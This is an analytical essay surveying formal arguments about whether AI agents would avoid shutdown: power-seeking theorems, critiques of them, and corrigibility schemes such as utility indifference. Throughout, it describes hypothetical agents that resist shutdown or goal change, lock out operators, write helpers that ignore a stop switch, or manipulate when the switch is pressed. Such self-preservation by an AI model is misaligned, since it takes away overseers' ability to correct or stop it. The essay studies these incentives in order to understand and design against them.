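The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the number of visits to each state times its reward. The numbers of visits don't depend on the rewards, so they describe the agent's options whatever its goal is.

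One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Swapping lower left with lower right, and upper left with upper right, turns the two left-hand policies into "stay" and "alternate" on the right. The right-hand state therefore has a copy of everything the left-hand state offers, plus the option to move up and stay. Swapping shutdown with lower right shows that the right-hand state also has a copy of shutdown's single option.

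The same swaps can be applied to reward functions. A reward function that gives 1 to both left-hand states and 0 to all others makes lower left worth 10 and lower right worth 0. After the swap, lower right is worth 10 and lower left is worth 0. Every reward function that makes lower left worth more has a swapped partner that makes lower right worth more, so lower right is worth more at least as often as lower left is.

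### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting permutations, the different ways to assign the same rewards to the states. If the agent can settle in three states, one of them shutdown, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1, there are six permutations. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, and a non-shutdown state gets it in the other four.

In this sense, an inequality holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the inequality as satisfy the reverse. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the permutations. The result is the same even if the starting function makes shutdown best, because the vote includes all of that function's permutations.

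The same definition applies to probability distributions over reward functions. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. There is then only one distribution to count, so the inequality holds for it.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals by a quantity they write in capitals:

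POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the discounted total into a reward per step.

With independent rewards between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent at lower right can settle in the better of two states. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so POWER there is 2/3. At lower left, POWER is about 0.59 when the discount factor is 0.9. It is lower than at lower right because an agent that prefers the upper state can be there only every other step.

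More POWER usually helps, but the action that leads to more of it isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions drawn this way, because the first is a detour for those goals. Their argument about shutdown therefore relies on counting the places where an agent could settle.

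### From the theorem to shutdown

Corollary 6.14 concerns agents that maximise average reward. If such an agent can settle somewhere other than a given state, then for most reward functions it does at least as well by doing so. If it has at least two other states to settle in, the reverse claim, that for most reward functions it does at least as well by settling in the given state, is false.

The corollary applies to shutdown, but equally to a robot that could idle forever on one spot in the middle of a room. Most reward functions don't make that spot the best place to stay, though the robot may cross it on the way to somewhere else. A robot can't pass through shutdown, so if it isn't going to stay there, it has to avoid entering. Turner and colleagues therefore infer that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where moving into a ghost leads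 to a single "game over" state, while moving away keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions favour moving away, even though most are unrelated to the game's own score.

In the eight-state example with uniform rewards, shutdown gives the highest average reward in about 24% of cases, the left room in 29% and the right room in 47%. The corollary alone guarantees only that shutdown is strictly best in at most half of the permutations. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner strengthens this by proving that the share of goals that favour seeking power grows with the amount of power at stake.

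The result for average reward doesn't necessarily hold for agents that discount. With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the three states it can enter next, and shutdown is best in a third of cases. An agent that maximises average reward also ignores one-off losses. Spending a thousand steps fitting a lock doesn't change its average over an unlimited future, so it would fit the lock for any lasting gain, however small. An agent that discounts would have to weigh the lost steps against the gain, as the chess program does under the price rule.

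The agent must also be able to find its options. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking the right action from an astronomically large number. An agent that doesn't know those actions can choose among only three states. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4, compared with 5/6 for the best of five. They compare this to a lottery, where some ticket would win but nobody would say the buyer has the power to win. Likewise, ways of preventing shutdown that a system could never discover shouldn't count among its options.

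### How this differs from the chess argument

Omohundro's chess program gives shutdown the lowest possible utility, so a single better alternative is enough to make it avoid shutdown. In Turner's count, rewards are drawn at random, so shutdown can have any reward, including the highest. Suppose an agent can end up in only two states, shutdown or a room with a chessboard and a weak opponent. The chess program always chooses the room, while an agent with randomly drawn rewards chooses shutdown half the time. Shutdown is usually not the best option for such an agent only because there are usually many other options.

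Having more alternatives does not by itself give the chess program a reason to stay on. If it could settle in any of a thousand rooms but could never win a game in any of them, its continuation value would be zero, even though staying on would be best for 99.9% of reward functions.

Subtracting a constant also has different effects. Taking a point off every game can make the chess program prefer shutdown, but taking a point off every state doesn't change the count, because shutdown is also a state and loses the point too.

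The count depends little on how well the agent chooses. A badly built agent that always settles in the state with the lowest reward stays on just as often as a competent one, because shutdown has the lowest of n independent rewards in 1 case in n. An agent that chose its final state at random would also shut down with a probability of 1 in n. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. The chess argument, by contrast, depends heavily on what the program does with its utility function, because a program that minimised its wins would do as well by shutting down as by losing every game.

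The two arguments therefore support different predictions. If a system's goal is to accumulate something that it can produce only while running, Omohundro's argument applies without a count. If we know only that the system has some preferences about how the world ends up, the counting argument applies, and its strength depends on how many outcomes the system can choose among.

### A model based on resources

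Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, instead divide the world into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states.

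Their theorems concern a region that the agent is indifferent to, meaning the region's state does not affect its utility. Suppose the agent can use the region to produce new resources without permanently losing any, as with solar panels that eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. If those resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every optimal strategy exploits the region. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

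Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, but it gives no weight to the bits in one region. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy and use that unit to flip a bit somewhere else. As long as the other regions start with enough zeros, it burns all the bits in the region it doesn't value, or all but one.

These theorems hold for any utility function of the right form, so they don't average over goals and don't need a definition of "most", but they assume a particular structure for the world and for the goal. They are also of little use for studying shutdown, because the agent stands outside the regions and nothing that happens in them can switch it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model can represent self-preservation "only crudely". One could add a rule that the agent loses every action that has any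 effect if certain regions enter certain states. An agent that was otherwise indifferent to those regions would then keep them out of those states whenever it could still improve the others enough to justify the resources this took. The chess program locks the door for the same reason, but the model reproduces this behavior only once someone adds the shutdown rule.

### A harmless place to stay

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems don't support the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity, partly because the claim that they will avoid shutdown is much weaker. Two of his objections also apply to the claim about shutdown.

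In one of them, he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. In the eight-state example, with a thousand Dreamland states and independent rewards, more than 99% of reward functions would favour going in.

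Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and would value them alike. But the original argument about shutdown relied on the number of states to predict what an agent will do, and that would no longer work. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for the second answer.

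Turner had already replied to a related objection, that what looks like one state might equally well be a million. In *MDPs are not subjective*, he says he once accepted this but now thinks it is wrong, because the way engineers encode an agent's observations and actions, together with the way its surroundings respond, determines how many states there are. If a game shows the same screen whenever a ghost catches Pac-Man, and the agent observes only the screen, that is one state. Saying that it is really an enormous number of states misdescribes the encoding. But Turner grants that if the ghost did lead to that many distinguishable endings, optimal policies would tend to go straight to it.

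This stops critics from inventing states on paper, but Thorstad's Dreamland does have many distinguishable states. For that case, Turner's reply amounts to accepting the first answer. Whether Dreamland would then work as a safety measure depends on whether a system's goal assigns different values to the states inside it. The chess program can't win games by counting sheep, so every state in Dreamland is worth zero to it, just like shutdown. To attract the program, a designer would have to fill Dreamland with weak opponents, which would require already knowing the program's goal.

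The second answer is better, but the investigator then has to count outcomes that have different values under the goal, rather than individual states. If a goal gives all thousand sheep-counting states the same value, Dreamland acts as a single state and is best in about 24% of cases, as shutdown was. The same correction applies to the states outside. If a goal also gave every state in both rooms one shared value, the agent would have only two outcomes to compare, and shutdown would be best half the time. Many tasks do give different values to many outcomes that a system can bring about only while it is running, so the prediction often still holds. But it then depends on what goals are like, which the symmetry of the environment can't establish.

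### What permuted goals say about one agent

Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its rewards. In the eight-state example, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, the lower and upper states on the left at 2 each, those on the right at 1 each, and the start and the two entrances at 0. It maximises these values, so it shuts down. The same eight values can be assigned to the states in 1,680 ways, and shutdown alone has the highest average reward in only 321 of them, or 19%. The agent still shuts down, because it has the original values, not the permuted ones.

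The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with a permuted goal, and Thorstad denies that this follows from the count. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he says it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values the other way round. With blackmail added at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, but nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. He expects an advanced agent that has learned about morality from reasonable, if imperfect, training data to be similarly unlikely to end up with permuted values.

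Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may still be hard to find a version of the reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The best defence of counting permutations is that it represents ignorance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an investigator should assume about an agent whose final goals are completely unknown. The investigator has no reason to think the agent values one outcome more than another, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes shouldn't change a utility function's probability. The investigator also has no reason to rule out a whole range of utility functions in advance. On this reading, the count gives a starting probability, which evidence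 about the agent's training should then change.

The starting probability may matter very little. Suppose an agent can settle in any of a thousand states, and training has a 0.9 probability of giving it a goal that favours accepting shutdown. If training fails, its goal is effectively random. The probability that staying on is best is then 0.1 × 0.999, or about 10%. With only two states, it would be 5%. The chance that training succeeds has a larger effect than the number of states. Thorstad would also question whether failed training leaves a random goal, since a near miss may still resemble what the designers wanted. The answer depends on which goals training produces, which neither the theorem nor Tarsney's assumptions cover.

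### When chance decides

Tarsney thinks the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth, but he also finds a limit to it. He drops the assumption that utility is a sum of rewards over time and lets the agent value final outcomes in any way. He then proves that an investigator who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't always rank its options by how much power they give.

Suppose an agent that shuts down gets outcome A for certain, while one that stays on gets B or C with equal probability and can't influence which. If the utilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.9 and 1 in some order, shutdown is better in four of the six permutations, because 0.9 and 1 are each higher than the average of the other two utilities. If the utilities are 0, 0.1 and 1, shutdown is better in only two of the six. Staying on leads to more possible outcomes in both cases, but it is better in most permutations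 only in the second. If the agent could choose between B and C, staying on would be best in four of the six permutations with either set of utilities.

The case for staying on therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose among. Outcomes that merely might happen to it don't count in the same way. A system that can do little to affect its future may have no general reason to keep running, however varied that future is. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that any other agent has.

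### Turner's view of the theorem's reach

The 2019 paper ends by cautioning that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner went further in his thesis, arguing that since most possible goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This conclusion also requires that the agent's goal be about as likely to favour resistance as one drawn at random from the goals counted. Thorstad disputes that premise.

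Turner has since become more cautious about what the theorem describes, and now regards the focus on optimal policies as misleading for work on AI safety. *The Veto Variable* notes his argument that trained policies don't optimise reward, and treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss. If he is right, even a complete count of reward functions wouldn't be a count of trained systems' goals. A footnote in a later version of the 2019 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, says the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. It adds that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward only for victory, and sometimes false.

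## Judging which goals a system is likely to have

Suppose 99 of 100 possible goals favour staying on. An investigator can turn this count into a 99% prediction only by assuming that the system is equally likely to have any of the hundred. Otherwise the investigator has to weight each goal by its probability:

P(staying on is best) = sum over all goals of P(the system has that goal) × (1 if the goal favours staying on, 0 if not)

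A system's training is evidence of its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), Gallow says that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible goals. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. People who treat all goals as equally likely often appeal to this thesis. If it is true, nobody can infer a system's goals from its intelligence alone, but they can still consider how it was trained.

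### From useful to pursued

In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that some things, including survival, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and denies that the second follows from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow says that becoming a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't likely to try, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway.

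Likewise, if the chess program's hardware had 3 days of life left, survival would still be useful to the program, but not useful enough to justify the lock. When resistance takes little effort, survival doesn't have to be as useful to justify it. A program that could stay on by changing one line of a file would give up almost nothing by doing so, unless it also valued obedience.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin mainly questions the idea that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal, but he says his argument extends to other dangerous behaviour. On the usual view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be under some baseline, and he argues that the obvious baselines all fail.

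Suppose the baseline is what the chess program would otherwise do, which is hire the guard. Locking the door gives 5,694 expected wins and hiring the guard gives 5,881, so locking the door wouldn't count as promoting winning, even though doing nothing gives only 4,200. Sharadin's remedy is to compare actions in pairs, so that locking the door promotes winning relative to doing nothing but not relative to hiring the guard.

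The claim that resisting shutdown promotes most goals is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative to resisting. Sharadin concludes that arguments from instrumental convergence give us no reason to be scared. His objection has more force against a general claim about most goals and situations than against the chess argument, which lists and compares the alternatives. An agent facing shutdown may be able to ask for more time or leave notes for a successor, and either might serve its goal better than resistance.

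### Decision procedures that people can redirect

Turner and colleagues' theorem about permuted reward functions covers agents that choose optimally, which trained systems rarely do. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition. It applies to any decision procedure with a parameter, such as a utility function, the reward function used in training, or just a number. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if the same rearrangement turns every parameter value that makes it favour the first set into one that makes it favour the second.

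In one example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to end the game with a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a utility maximiser chooses death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. The same swaps turn any assignment of utilities that leads to death into two different assignments that lead to survival.

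The theorem generalises this count. If n rearrangements redirect the procedure and always produce different parameters, at least n parameters favour the second set for every one that favours the first. The procedure doesn't have to maximise anything. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A procedure that chooses death for every parameter isn't retargetable.

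That exception matters for shutdown. If engineers hard-code a system's response to a stop command, and training can't change that code, the theorem doesn't apply to the response. The theorem may still apply widely to other behavior. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more powerful, because people want to direct a general-purpose system to many different tasks.

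But the theorem counts parameter settings, and engineers choose which setting to use. If five settings make the system avoid shutdown and one makes it accept shutdown, the system has a five-in-six chance of avoiding shutdown when someone picks the setting by rolling a die. An engineer who wants the system to accept shutdown, and knows which setting does that, will choose that one.

### Goals that fit the training

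Engineers rarely know exactly what goal a reward function will produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function, though not necessarily the one its designers used. They consider only the reward functions for which everything the agent does in its training situations is optimal, and they call the set of these functions the training-compatible goal set.

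An agent was trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its training. When a later test put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent now enters a new state where one action shuts it down. In training, it never visited the shutdown state or any other state it can reach from this new one. Swapping the rewards of two of these unvisited states can't change which actions were best in training, so if the original goal fits the training, the altered goal does too.

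When a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, such as a charging dock, can make the agent stay on instead. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but collects the dock's reward at every visit. The swap is sure to make the agent stay on if its discounted visits to the dock add up to more than 1.

Whether they do depends on the discount factor. Suppose a robot could shut down, or could instead reach the dock nine steps later and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted visits to the dock add up to 0.9⁹/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.87. With a factor of 0.8, they add up to only about 0.67.

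| Discount factor | Rewards before the swap | Values before the swap | Values after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shutdown 5, dock 1 | Shutdown 5, dock 3.9 | Shutdown 1, dock 19.4 |
| 0.8 | Shutdown 5, dock 4 | Shutdown 5, dock 2.7 | Shutdown 4, dock 3.4 |

The swap makes the robot stay on in the first row, but in the second row the robot still shuts down. For this dock, the discount factor has to be above about 0.82 for the robot to stay on.

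If n states meet the condition, each swap moves the high reward to a different state and so produces a different goal. For every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour staying on, a share of at least n/(n + 1). With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals, so the share is also the probability that training produces a goal that favours staying on.

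The result also depends on how the model scores shutdown. Turner and colleagues' agent received the shutdown reward at every later step. If Krakovna and Kramar's agent did too, the discount factor were 0.9, and the rewards were 5 for shutdown and 4 for the dock, then shutdown would be worth 50 before the swap and 40 after it. The dock would be worth 15.5 before and 19.4 after, so the robot would shut down both times.

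Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If shutdown gave a reward of −4 once and the dock gave −5 at every visit, the robot would shut down both before and after the swap, much as the chess program seeks shutdown when it loses a point for every defeat. They list this assumption and the need for a high discount factor among the limits of their result. They also acknowledge that cutting the new situation off from every state the agent saw in training is a major simplification.

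### How training changes the odds

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He asks us to imagine finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. We would leave it alone, even if we had never seen an albino snake. Pointing out that we could also kill it, or use it to scare children, would hardly change how likely we are to leave it alone.

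Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, a goal that favours walking away is no more likely than its counterpart that favours theft, and each additional option makes walking away less likely. Thorstad replies that leading AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and respond to them in new cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. Similarly, a system may infer from earlier cases that it should honour a shutdown request it has never encountered.

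We can express the disagreement as a weight, w. Suppose exactly one of n + 1 compatible goals favours shutdown, and training makes it w times as likely as each of the others. The probability of shutdown is then w/(w + n). With nine other goals, this is 10% if w is 1, 50% if w is 9 and 90% if w is 81. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption means that w is 1. If Thorstad is right that extra options hardly matter, w must grow with n. That could happen if the system treats every way of staying on as the same act of disobedience. It is less likely if the system has learned to judge each option by something else, such as how many points it brings.

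The CoinRun result supports part of each position. Training shaped the agent's behavior in a new situation, as Thorstad expects, but the agent had learned to follow the wrong feature. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad discusses a similar agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Staying on could become a goal in the same way, because an agent is always running when it collects a reward. The agent would then value survival for its own sake, rather than for the instrumental reasons Omohundro described.

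Thorstad answers that such mistakes come from very simple agents, and that broader training makes them less likely. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about the goal it would follow through a long task, because a system can describe what people want without being guided by it.

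Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that more experience of both could make systems safer, but he denies that the theorem is evidence of such a gap. This leaves Krakovna and Kramar's result conditional on training. If training gives a system no guidance about shutdown, w may be close to 1, and the number of ways to stay on then matters a great deal. An investigator should therefore find out whether the system received stop requests in training, whether some came in the middle of tasks, and whether complying scored higher than carrying on.

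### Survival when the goals are random

Knowing nothing about a system's goals isn't a reason to think it will probably try to survive. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns a random number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that better satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Each world includes the choice Sia made, so Sia can care about how a result comes about as well as the result.

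With only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so if it must either shut down or stay on with no further decisions to make, there is a 50% chance that it prefers to stay on. With n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which means at least 25% with three options and 12.5% with four.

Gallow does find some biases when there are more options or later choices. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. Averaging over many possible results pulls an option's expected utility towards the middle, and the best of several options usually lies far from the middle. Suppose shutdown has one certain result, while two ways of staying on each have four equally likely results. Shutdown is then best in about 40% of cases, rather than a third. Gallow notes that a novel and disruptive agent may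 leave more to chance by protecting its life than by ending it.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or take on new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two random values, while changing them gives it only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best in two thirds of cases. This tendency can lead a system to resist shutdown when its operator wants to switch it off to change its goals.

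Finally, Sia tends to choose options that allow more choices later. If it is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one, waiting on the first day is best in nine cases out of ten. The same bias can favour risking death, as in a game Gallow describes. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Ten of the eleven possible plans begin by pulling the trigger. Those plans aren't all equally likely to be best, but an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance is still much more likely to start by playing than by taking the safe option.

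Gallow therefore finds no general bias towards survival, and the biases he does find may be small. He points out that people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. Tarsney, who doesn't claim that real systems have random goals, thinks the exact figure matters less, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

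Tarsney also finds a stronger case for survival, because he makes a different assumption about outcomes. He assumes that a system could stay on and do nothing, leaving every outcome as likely as it would be after shutdown. Staying on then gives the system everything shutdown would, and usually more.

Suppose shutdown leaves outcomes A, B and C equally likely. If the system stays on, it can leave those probabilities alone or move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, shutdown has an expected utility of 0.5 and staying on has 0.6. The system would prefer to stay on under any goal that doesn't value all three outcomes equally, since it can move probability from its worst outcome to its best. With the utilities above, it would accept a risk of up to one in six of ending up with its worst outcome if that were the only way to stay on.

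How much risk a system would accept to avoid shutdown depends on its goal. Suppose shutdown makes ten outcomes equally likely, and a system that stays on can choose any of them. A system that values nine of them at 1 and the other at 0 expects a value of 0.9 from shutdown, so it would accept at most a 10% risk of the worst outcome to stay on. A system that values one at 1 and the others at 0 expects only 0.1 from shutdown, so it would accept a risk of up to 90%. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please".

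Gallow and Tarsney disagree mainly because Gallow's Sia can value the same result differently depending on how it came about. A program that counts only wins would value 6,000 wins the same whether they came after it locked the door or after it hired a guard. Gallow's method gives those two futures unrelated values, so it fits goals about results poorly. But Tarsney's assumption can fail too, as he partly concedes by calling it an idealisation. A program that stays on and does nothing still occupies the machine its successor needs, and an operator who finds it running after ordering a shutdown may react. These differences may hardly matter for goals about distant results, but they matter much more for a system that values obedience or wants its successor to start on time.

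Tarsney allows that agents may also have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent should think an aversion no more likely than an attraction, which would leave the general tendency to seek power in place. Investigators judging whether a system will resist shutdown often know more than this. Developers commonly train systems to follow instructions, and few would want one that enjoys resisting. An aversion to resisting shutdown is therefore more likely than an attraction to it, but it may not be strong enough to outweigh the instrumental reasons to resist.

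### Goals that may not last

Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities won't change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues against goal preservation by distinguishing means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, and on this view an agent can drop a goal without violating it.

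The argument is about whether agents keep their goals, but it affects predictions about shutdown because an agent that drops a goal loses any reason to stay on that depended on it. Suppose an investigator thinks a system would resist shutdown with probability 0.9 if it still had its present goal, but that there is a 0.4 probability that it will have dropped that goal before the operator tries to shut it down. If the new goal doesn't favour staying on, the probability of resistance is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

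A system that takes a new goal from each instruction could change goals many times a day, and an operator might be able to remove its reason to resist by giving it something else to do.

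## Writing a utility function without the incentive

A penalty for disobedience can outweigh the chess program's reason to lock the door but doesn't remove it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would prefer a design that never produces the incentive. A designer could try crediting the program with the wins it loses through shutdown, training it to have no preference about how long it runs, or making shutdown its goal.

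### Paying the program for its lost wins

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores normal operation, and another, U_S, scores how well the agent shuts down. The simplest way to combine them is to use U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't.

Suppose the chess program gets a fixed score of k wins for shutting down when the operator presses the switch. As before, he presses it with probability 0.3, or 0.05 if the program gives up 6 wins to lock the door.

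Do nothing: 0.7 × 6,000 + 0.3k

Lock the door: 0.95 × 5,994 + 0.05k

Locking the door is better if k is below about 5,977. But the program might also be able to spend the day provoking the operator, which would raise the probability of a press to 0.9. Provoking him is better than doing nothing if k is above about 6,001. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that somebody presses it.

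Any k between those figures removes both incentives. The range shrinks towards exactly 6,000 as locks and provocations lose the program fewer wins, and it moves whenever the program's expected number of wins changes. If the program got faster hardware and expected 9,000 wins, a score of 6,000 would no longer be enough to keep it from locking the door.

The compensation therefore has to follow the program's prospects. The idea comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. A superintelligent AI could simply take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent. Soares and colleagues' version adds a correction, f:

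U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, and E is the expected value given what follows the bar.

Let U_S give the chess program 1 for shutting down after a press and 0 for playing on. If the program does nothing beforehand, f is 6,000 − 1 = 5,999. After a press, shutting down is worth 6,000 and playing on 5,999, so it shuts down. Before the press, doing nothing is worth 6,000 whether or not the operator presses the switch, and locking the door is worth 5,994 either way. The probability of a press no longer affects the comparison, so the program leaves the door open. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't accept any loss in U_N to change that probability.

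*Human Control* points out that a single press can represent one moment in a longer task. But the designer then needs a correction for every possible history up to the press.

### Why the program neglects its switch

The program gives up nothing to change the probability that the switch is pressed, so it also gives up nothing to keep the switch working. Suppose a wire to the switch has come loose, and mending it would take the time of one game, which is worth an average of 0.6 wins. The program's expected utility is 6,000 if it ignores the wire and 5,999.4 if it mends it, so it ignores the wire.

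The designer can't fix this by adding a penalty to U_S. Suppose the program writes a helper program that runs on another machine and finds opponents for it. Making the helper obey the switch takes 0.1 wins' worth of extra work. The designer subtracts 1,000 from U_S if the helper is still running after the switch is pressed.

| | Helper obeys the switch | Helper ignores the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wins if nobody presses | 5,999.9 | 6,000 |
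| U_S after a press | 1 | −999 |
| Correction f | 5,998.9 | 6,999 |
| Total after a press | 5,999.9 | 6,000 |

The correction cancels the whole penalty, so the program writes the helper that ignores the switch. A larger penalty would not change this, because the correction would grow by the same amount. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong article on a close variant, credits the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. It recommends being suspicious of any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function, as f does with U_S.

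### Pressing the switch on bad news

The correction gives the program the utility it expects if nobody presses the switch. The program can raise that expected utility by controlling when the switch is pressed.

Suppose the program will learn tomorrow whether its future opponents are weak, which would mean 9,000 wins, or strong, which would mean 3,000. The two are equally likely, so waiting is worth 6,000. The program could instead build an arm that presses the switch if the opponents are strong. The switch would then stay unpressed only if they are weak, so the expected total without a press is 9,000, and the correction makes the total after a press 9,000 as well. The program therefore builds the arm, although it will actually win only 4,500 games on average. Soares and colleagues, who use a coin toss as their example, call this an incentive to "manage the news".

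The same flaw can bring back the reason to resist. Suppose the operator plans to switch the program off if its opponents are weak, because easy wins bore him. If he doesn't press the switch, the opponents must be strong, so the program expects 3,000 wins in that case. A lock that stopped him from ever pressing the switch would raise that to 6,000, so the program would give up nearly 3,000 wins to get the lock. Compensation removes the reason to prevent a press only if the press is unrelated to how well the program expects to do. Operators usually have a reason for switching a system off, so this condition may often fail.

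Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. The correction could use what the program would have won if that particular press had not happened. After the arm pressed the switch, the program would be credited with only 3,000 wins, so it would gain nothing by building the arm. They expect the neglected switch to be harder to fix, because the method depends on making up for losses after a press.

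Even without an arm, the compensated program plans as if nobody will ever press the switch. Suppose the operator will shut it down tonight with probability 0.9. The program could give up today's 6 wins to study openings that would bring 10 extra wins later. Studying lowers its real expected total by 5 wins, since it has only a 0.1 chance of using what it learns. But the program ignores the chance of shutdown, so it calculates a gain of 4 wins and chooses to study.

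### Thornley's theorem

Compensation depends on an exact tie between being switched off and carrying on. Thornley proves what happens without one. In *The Shutdown Problem*, his agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press. He makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
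- If it likes a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
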